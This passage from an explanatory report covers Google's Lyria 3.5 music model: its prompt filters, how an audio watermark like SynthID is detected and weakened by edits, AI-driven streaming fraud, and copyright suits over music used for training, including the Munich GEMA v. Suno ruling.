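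Flow Music users can keep a verse they like and replace only the chorus. They can also adjust the tempo and duration of individual elements, such as the vocals or drums, The Decoder reported. AI Studio's composer mode, which Google says requires a paid API key, gives developers more control over the request but does not let them edit a finished recording.

iMagazine's *Fabryka muzycznego spamu* (2026), a Polish commentary whose title means "music spam factory", considers the lack of editing disqualifying for composers and producers. In Gemini, it objects, users get a finished file and can't change individual instruments or the mix. The criticism fits Gemini and the API. It does not fit Flow Music, where users can split a song into stems.

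### Google DeepMind's Lyria page

By 10 November, Google DeepMind's Lyria family page was titled "Lyria 3.5" and described the model as "our most advanced music generation model". The company had used nearly the same phrase for Lyria 3, so the phrase mainly shows which model was newest.

In the Lyria 3 version of the page, Google DeepMind describes songs of up to three minutes, vocals in different languages, and tracks based on an uploaded image. It suggests that users can start from a rough idea, such as an upbeat birthday tune, or specify details like tempo and dynamics. It also points to two related models: Lyria RealTime, for interactive music, and an open model that researchers and musicians can run themselves.

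To show professional use, that version features the animated short *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, which Yung Spielburg scored with help from Lyria. Google DeepMind calls some of the resulting sounds "technically impossible" to create in any other way, but gives no evidence. That version mentions no limit on the music except the three-minute maximum, and it includes no test scores, description of the training recordings or list of common errors. The developer guide covers known weaknesses, such as varying results and inexact lengths.

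### Filters for voices and lyrics

Google's safety filters check every prompt and block requests for a particular artist's voice or for copyrighted lyrics. The Next Web's *Google brings its Lyria 3.5 music model to every Gemini user* pointed out that these two rules closely match what a Munich court held against Suno on 31 July, but Google has not linked them to that case.

The voice filter is easiest to apply when a prompt contains a famous name. Users can also describe a voice without naming anyone, and Google encourages this with suggestions such as an "airy female soprano" or a raspy rock singer. Most such descriptions fit thousands of singers, but a detailed enough one could produce a voice close to a particular person's, and a filter that looks for names would not block it. Gizmodo's reviewer described Black Midi without naming the band, though the resulting song sounded little like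 them.

Lyrics pose a different problem because users may legitimately paste in their own. To tell a user's original verse from a published one, the filter needs known lyrics to compare it with. It could recognize a well-known chorus but miss an obscure song or a famous one with a few words changed. Google has not published how often the filters miss such cases or block harmless requests.

When Google launched Lyria 3, it said that filters also compare generated tracks with existing content and that users can report possible infringements, according to The Decoder's *Google brings AI music generation to Gemini with Lyria 3*. Checking the tracks can catch problems that the prompt doesn't reveal. The guide for Lyria 3.5 mentions only the check on prompts, though Google may have kept the check on tracks without documenting it there.

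According to Google DeepMind's model card for Lyria 3 and later versions, specialists from outside the development team tried to make the model break its safety rules. The card does not report what they found.

### How an audio watermark works

Every song from Lyria 3.5 carries the SynthID watermark. Google has published only an outline of how SynthID alters a song's spectrogram, but a simpler textbook method shows how a program can hide a signal in music and find it again.

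The program starts with a secret pattern of +1s and −1s, one for each of many points in the spectrogram. It makes the sound very slightly stronger wherever the pattern has +1 and slightly weaker wherever it has −1. To look for the watermark later, a detector that knows the pattern computes

score = average of (deviation from the expected strength × pattern value).

The positive and negative products nearly cancel out in an unmarked song, while each point in a marked song shifts the average slightly in the same direction.

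Suppose the strength at each point varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, the watermark shifts it by 0.02, and a three-minute song has 100,000 points. Scores for unmarked songs have a standard deviation of 1 ÷ √100,000, or about 0.0032. A marked song scores about 0.02, more than six times that standard deviation. The change at any one point is tiny compared with the music's variation, but averaging over the whole song makes it detectable.

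Editing a song makes its watermark harder to detect. A 30-second excerpt has a sixth of the full song's points, so the standard deviation of the random scores rises to 0.0077, and the watermark's score is only 2.6 times that. If compression halved the strength of the pattern in the full song, the ratio would fall to 3.2. Playing the song slightly faster would move the points out of line with the pattern, so the detector would have to try several speeds.

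The developers also have to set the minimum score that counts as a detection. If they set it at five standard deviations, the detector will falsely flag only about one unmarked song in 3.5 million, but it will usually miss the 30-second excerpt.

Google's system may handle these problems better than this simple one, since developers can train a neural network to detect watermarks in audio they have deliberately compressed or distorted. Google designed SynthID to survive such changes. Lyria's files are MP3s by default, so the watermark must survive at least one round of compression to be useful. But neither Google's developer guide nor the model card reports how often the detector still finds the watermark after compression, cropping or other edits.

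Anyone can check a file by uploading it to Gemini and asking whether Google's AI made it. Gemini looks for a SynthID watermark, and Google says it will also "use its own reasoning" to answer. A detected watermark is strong evidence, much stronger than Gemini's reasoning about a song, so it helps to ask which of the two the answer is based on. If Gemini finds no watermark, the song could still come from another company's AI.

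The watermark also has a legal purpose. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required generative AI providers to mark their output in a machine-readable form, and PPC Land considers SynthID sufficient for that. Depending on the content, a business that uses a Lyria song in an advertisement may separately have to tell the audience that the song is AI-generated, which an inaudible watermark would not do.

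### AI songs on streaming services

iMagazine's main objection to the September release concerns streaming services, which it describes as already drowning in synthetic music. It argues that the API gives mass producers an industrial tool, and that many of them upload songs in order to collect royalties from fake plays. Google also owns YouTube Music, so iMagazine expects it to spend millions filtering out the kind of material its own model helps to make.

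The best-known figures come from Deezer, a French streaming service. According to The Next Web, more than half of the new tracks uploaded to Deezer are AI-generated, and about 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks arrive every day. iMagazine puts the share at 44%, probably from an earlier count. AI-generated tracks account for only 1% to 3% of listening, and up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent.

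In the usual form of this fraud, someone uploads many songs and has bots play them. Services typically pay royalties according to each song's share of plays, so the fake plays take money from musicians with real listeners. Having many songs helps the fraudster because a few thousand plays of each look less suspicious than millions of plays of one.

The two sets of figures suggest that few people want to hear most of this music. If AI tracks received 2% of all plays and 85% of those were fake, real plays of AI tracks would make up only 0.3% of the total. This estimate is rough because 85% is the upper end of the fraud estimate, and the listening figure may cover a different period or already exclude some fake plays. Still, the volume of AI music seems to affect royalties, search results and the cost of running a service more than it affects what people choose to listen to.

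Cheap generation makes the fraud easier. At an illustrative rate of 0.3 cents a play, 27 plays would cover the $0.08 that a song costs through the API. But fraudsters did not need Lyria 3.5 for this, since Suno was already popular and Flow Music's Starter plan offered songs for a sixth of the API's price. Deezer's published figures do not show how many of the tracks came from Lyria, so they can't establish that the September release made the problem worse.

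The size of Gemini's audience is a better reason for concern. Most people who make a birthday song in Gemini presumably send it to a friend, but if one in a thousand of its 950 million monthly users released one song a month, that would be nearly 32,000 songs a day, about a third of what Deezer now receives from all AI generators.

Watermarking can help with part of this. A streaming service with access to a SynthID detector could scan each upload, label the songs that Lyria made and leave them out of its recommendations, even if the uploader claimed to have recorded them in a studio. Apple Music's labeling system, introduced in March, instead relies on record labels and distributors to declare their use of AI, and PPC Land found no published method for checking what they declare.

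However, PPC Land notes that a Lyria song remains unidentified on any platform that does not check for SynthID. The detector also recognizes only Google's watermark, so a service would need other methods to identify songs from Suno, which has moved to add its own watermarks, and from open models, which anyone can modify.

Songs that combine AI and human work are harder to classify. If a musician records live vocals over a Lyria drum stem, a detected watermark would not show how much of the song was AI-generated. A band could also record its own version of a song that Lyria wrote. That recording would contain no watermark, because SynthID marks the sound, not the melody or words.

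A watermark also doesn't detect fraud, because some people enjoy AI songs and bots can also play human recordings. To stop fake plays, a service has to examine the listening accounts, for example by looking for hundreds that play the same 30-second loops all night.

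## The dispute over Lyria's training music, March to December 2026

Google has never specified which music it used to train any Lyria model. When it announced Lyria 3 Pro in March 2026, Google said it had trained Lyria 3 on material that it and YouTube may use under "our terms of service, partner agreements, and applicable law". A month earlier, it had said only that it was "very mindful of copyright and partner agreements". Google did not mention training or copyright in its launch post for Lyria 3.5, as Music Business Worldwide pointed out.

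Google's statement cites YouTube's terms of service, partner agreements and "applicable law", so it could include music that was not licensed. Everyone who uploads a video to YouTube accepts its terms of service. Google argues that this amounts to a license, but musicians are disputing that in court. Partner agreements are contracts with companies such as record labels and distributors. Some may include the right to train AI, but Google has not named any that do. Its May partnership with Believe gives artists access to Flow Music, which is separate from permission to train on their music. "Applicable law" could cover music that Google used without permission, if it believes the law allows this. In the United States, the usual argument would be fair use, which permits some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's consent. Google has not said how much of the music falls into each category.

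### The musicians' lawsuit

On 6 March 2026, ten independent musicians and a company that releases one band's music sued Google in federal court in Illinois. They include David Woulard, a Chicago firefighter who sings in the band Attack the Sound; Sam Kogon, a New York singer-songwriter; the four members of the Chicago band Directrix; and Magnus Fiennes, who composed the score for the BBC series *Death in Paradise*. They want to represent a larger class of musicians. All the plaintiffs except Kogon had already sued Suno and Udio, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Indie artists sue Google, claiming it mined music from YouTube*. Bloomberg Law's *Google Becomes Indie Artists’ Fourth AI Music Copyright Target* (2026) counted Google as the fourth AI developer the group had sued.

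The *Complaint* (2026) by the musicians' law firm, Loevy & Loevy, mainly accuses Google of copying the musicians' recordings, compositions and lyrics to train Lyria 3 without permission or payment. It also alleges that Google removed information identifying the owners, got around technical locks on music files, and extracted "voiceprints" from the singers in violation of an Illinois law on biometric data.

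The musicians can't point to any of their songs in Lyria's training data, because Google has not published a list. They make the accusation "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff has reason to suspect but cannot yet prove. They argue that Google researchers collected tens of millions of music videos from the internet, that the musicians' songs were on YouTube at the time, and that Google offered no way to opt out. This makes it plausible that Google used some of their music, but doesn't establish which songs or for which model.

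### Where the 44 million clips come from

The plaintiffs allege that Google copied "at least 44 million clips and 280,000 hours of music". The two numbers come from different research papers, and neither paper is about Lyria.

The clips come from a 2022 paper on MuLan, a Google model that matches music with written descriptions but does not generate any. The researchers gathered about 50 million music videos, took 30 seconds of audio from each, and kept 44 million clips after filtering. That is

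44,000,000 × 30 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 367,000 hours.

The 280,000 hours come from the 2023 paper on MusicLM. According to the complaint, that model's training data had 5 million clips, so the average length was

280,000 × 3,600 ÷ 5,000,000 ≈ 202 seconds,

or a little over three minutes. The complaint's phrase therefore combines the number of clips in one collection with the number of hours in another. The collections may also overlap, so adding them together could count some recordings twice.

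The figures of 44 million clips and 280,000 hours cover what Google collected from everyone. Bloomberg Law's summary went further than the complaint and said that Lyria 3 had used that much of "the artists' music", but 280,000 hours is 32 years of continuous sound, far more than the plaintiffs could have recorded.

To connect the papers to Lyria, the musicians allege that Google kept its copies of the recordings and reused them for each new model. Google may well have done so, since collecting and filtering millions of recordings is a lot of work, but the papers cannot show what happened after they were written. A Billboard article that the complaint also cites is closer in time, published in January 2024, two months after the first Lyria. In it, four sources with knowledge of Google's talks with record labels said that the company had trained on major-label recordings before it approached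 the owners. However, the sources were anonymous and spoke about the major labels' music, not that of independent artists.

The complaint also compares Lyria 3 with Magenta RealTime, the open model that Google trained on roughly 190,000 hours of stock music. Magenta RealTime mostly produces instrumentals, while Lyria 3 can sing, and the musicians attribute the difference to copyrighted recordings. The comparison can't show whether Google had permission. A model that sings surely needs recordings with vocals, but a company could license them, and the two models also differ in design and purpose.

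Another weakness of the complaint is that it describes a system that learns to predict tokens, as MusicLM did, whereas Lyria 3's model card describes latent diffusion. This makes little difference to the main accusation, because developers need copies of recordings to train either kind of model. It could matter more for the voiceprint claim, which depends on what the training process extracted from each singer's voice.

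### Google's defense: the YouTube license

On 8 June, Google asked the court to dismiss the case. A court considering such a request generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation of the law. Google (2026) could therefore argue for dismissal without revealing what it had trained on. It called the idea that it had used these musicians' works an "unsupported hypothesis", which is not a denial.

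Google's main argument is that the musicians gave permission. They made their songs available on YouTube and, Google says, accepted its terms of service by doing so. Those terms give YouTube and its affiliates, including Google, a royalty-free license to use, reproduce and make derivative works from the uploaded content. A copyright owner can't sue a licensee for doing what the license allows.

If this is right, Google doesn't have to negotiate with artists who upload directly to YouTube or pay them for training, as Complete Music Update's *Google says any music uploaded to YouTube is fair game* explained. It also doesn't need to rely on fair use, the more common defense in AI cases. Fair use often depends on disputed facts, such as whether the new product harms the market for the originals. Google hopes to win on the license before either side has to produce evidence.

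For the musicians who had registered their works before suing, as US law requires, the license is the only separate argument in the motion against the claim that Google copied their music for training. If the court rejects that argument, the claim can proceed, and the musicians could demand records of what Google used. Google points out that Michael Mell, an Atlanta producer, and the members of Directrix had not registered their works in time. It objects to most of the other claims for different reasons, for instance that the musicians have not identified any Lyria song that infringes their rights.

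The musicians responded on 29 June. According to MLex's *Musicians defend US claims against Google over YouTube uploads* (2026), they argued that the terms allow YouTube to use uploads "in connection with the service", but not to train and sell a competing music generator. They also denied that they had personally uploaded any work, that they had accepted the version of the terms that Google chose, that they had authority to bind every rights owner, or that they had granted AI-training rights for individual works. They said a declaration from Google's lawyer cannot settle these questions at this stage.

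The complaint supports the musicians better than Google suggests on who agreed to the terms. Google says the musicians "uploaded the underlying audio files directly" and cites several paragraphs of the complaint, but in those paragraphs the musicians say only that their music is available on YouTube and other services. Directrix delivers its songs through a distributor, EmuBands. The complaint doesn't list YouTube among the services that carry Mell's music, although it later says that all the plaintiffs' works were there. If a distributor delivered a song, Google's rights may depend on its contract with that distributor and on what the band had authorized the distributor to grant. Google might still have a valid license, but it would need other documents to prove it.

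A song normally has one copyright for the composition and another for the recording, and the two may belong to different people. A singer who uploads a recording of someone else's song can't give Google the songwriter's rights.

Google has a stronger case on what the license covers. In the 2008 and 2012 versions of the terms, as Google quotes them, users allow YouTube to use their content in connection with its and its affiliates' business. Read literally, that includes a music generator made by Google, which is an affiliate of YouTube. The musicians can reply that nobody who uploaded a song in 2012 expected this, and that such a broad reading would let Google do almost anything with any video. Google cites a 2022 decision in which a New York court dismissed copyright claims against YouTube because of the same license language, but that case was not about training AI.

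The musicians' best argument against dismissal could later make it harder for them to represent a class. They would have to show that the members' claims have enough in common for one court to decide them together, which is difficult if each song's claim depends on who uploaded it, when, and under which contract. Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Vast Copyright Licenses Could Complicate AI Class Suit* (2026) reported that in February a California judge was already struggling with this problem in a case that authors and visual artists had brought against Google.

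Google admits that the YouTube license does not cover the voiceprint claim, because the Illinois law requires a separate written release. It argues instead that federal copyright law overrides the claim and that the musicians are only guessing that voiceprints exist. The complaint cites a privacy notice for ProducerAI, which says that voice features may extract a voiceprint from a vocal recording. The notice is about features of the service, so it is weak evidence of how Google trained Lyria.

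At the end of July, Music Business Worldwide reported that Google's position was still "being tested in court". It is unclear whether Judge Sunil Harjani has since ruled on the motion. The complaint targets Lyria 3 and predates Lyria 3.5, so a ruling would not automatically settle how Google could train the newer model.

### The record labels against Suno and Udio

The major labels sued Suno and Udio in June 2024. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner later settled with both companies. At the end of July 2026, Sony was still suing both, and Universal was still suing Suno. Sony had filed another suit against Udio on 20 July, naming more than 30,000 recordings. Several of the remaining cases involve stream-ripping, or downloading music from a service that only allows people to play it. YouTube uses a "rolling cipher" to make this harder. In April, according to Bloomberg Law's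 *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator's Dismissal Bid* (2026), a judge let Sony pursue its claim that Udio had illegally circumvented YouTube's protections. Courts have allowed similar claims against Suno, both in Universal's case and in a separate suit described in Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno* (2026). The courts decided only that the allegations were sufficient for the cases to continue. The decisions are also hard to apply to Google, which owns YouTube and argues that it did not need to circumvent any protections because the musicians had given it the files.

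### The Munich ruling against Suno

A German court has already decided a case against an AI music company. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, composers and publishers, sued Suno in January 2025 over six well-known songs, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and "Atemlos durch die Nacht". On 31 July 2026 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favor.

Suno did not dispute that all six songs were in the training data for version 3 of its model, according to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*. Relatively simple prompts made the model reproduce the songs, and the court concluded that it had memorized them. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and these can end up holding enough of a song for the model to recreate it. The court treated this as a copy of the song. Versions of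 the model were stored on German servers, so there were copies in Germany even though Suno had done all its training in the United States.

European law allows people to copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Suno relied on this exception, but the court held that it doesn't cover songs that the model retains and can reproduce.

Suno also argued that users were responsible for the songs they generated with complex prompts, but the court held Suno responsible. According to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026), complying with the EU's AI Act is not a defense either. By this reasoning, using SynthID to meet the Act's requirements wouldn't protect Google from a copyright claim.

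Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) calls the judgment the first European ruling that AI training done entirely outside the EU can still lead to liability under German copyright law. The Munich court also applied US law and decided that fair use did not protect Suno. It ordered Suno to stop copying the six songs for training in the United States, storing them in the model, and offering that model in Germany, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*. Suno must also pay damages and tell GEMA how it used the songs. The law firm CMS adds that the court found Suno had downloaded songs by stream-ripping.

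GEMA presents the ruling as confirmation that AI companies need a license and must pay for the music they use. The orders themselves cover only six songs and one company. For another German court to reach similar conclusions about Google, it would need evidence about Lyria:

| What the Munich court held | Facts about Suno | What a case against Google would need |
|---|---|---|
| A model can contain copies of songs | The six songs were in the training data, and the model reproduced them | Evidence that Lyria can reproduce particular protected songs |
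| The provider is responsible for the outputs | Relatively simple prompts were enough | An infringing song that Lyria made from an ordinary prompt |
| Training in the United States can break the law | Suno copied the songs without a license, including by stream-ripping | Proof that Google trained on the songs, and a finding that its own licenses did not cover this |

Google offers Lyria 3.5 to Gemini users worldwide, so it could face the same questions about jurisdiction. Unlike Suno, Google could cite YouTube's terms and its contracts with partners in its defense. But permission from the performer who uploaded a recording might not be enough against GEMA, because GEMA's case concerned the compositions.

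Google's filters for artists' voices and copyrighted lyrics could prevent some infringing outputs, but they do not remove anything from the model. If Lyria had memorized a song, the Munich court's reasoning could make the stored copy illegal even if a filter always blocked the song. An outsider would find it very hard to prove the memorization without getting the model to reproduce the song.

The Munich judgment was not final when the law firms analyzed it in August. Suno could appeal, but it is unclear whether it has. GEMA's November 2025 victory over OpenAI was already before the Munich appeals court, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) and Reed Smith. Reed Smith also expected the EU's highest court to rule in September in *Like Company*, a Hungarian publisher's case against Google over its chatbot. The ruling could affect how German courts apply European copyright law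 to AI.
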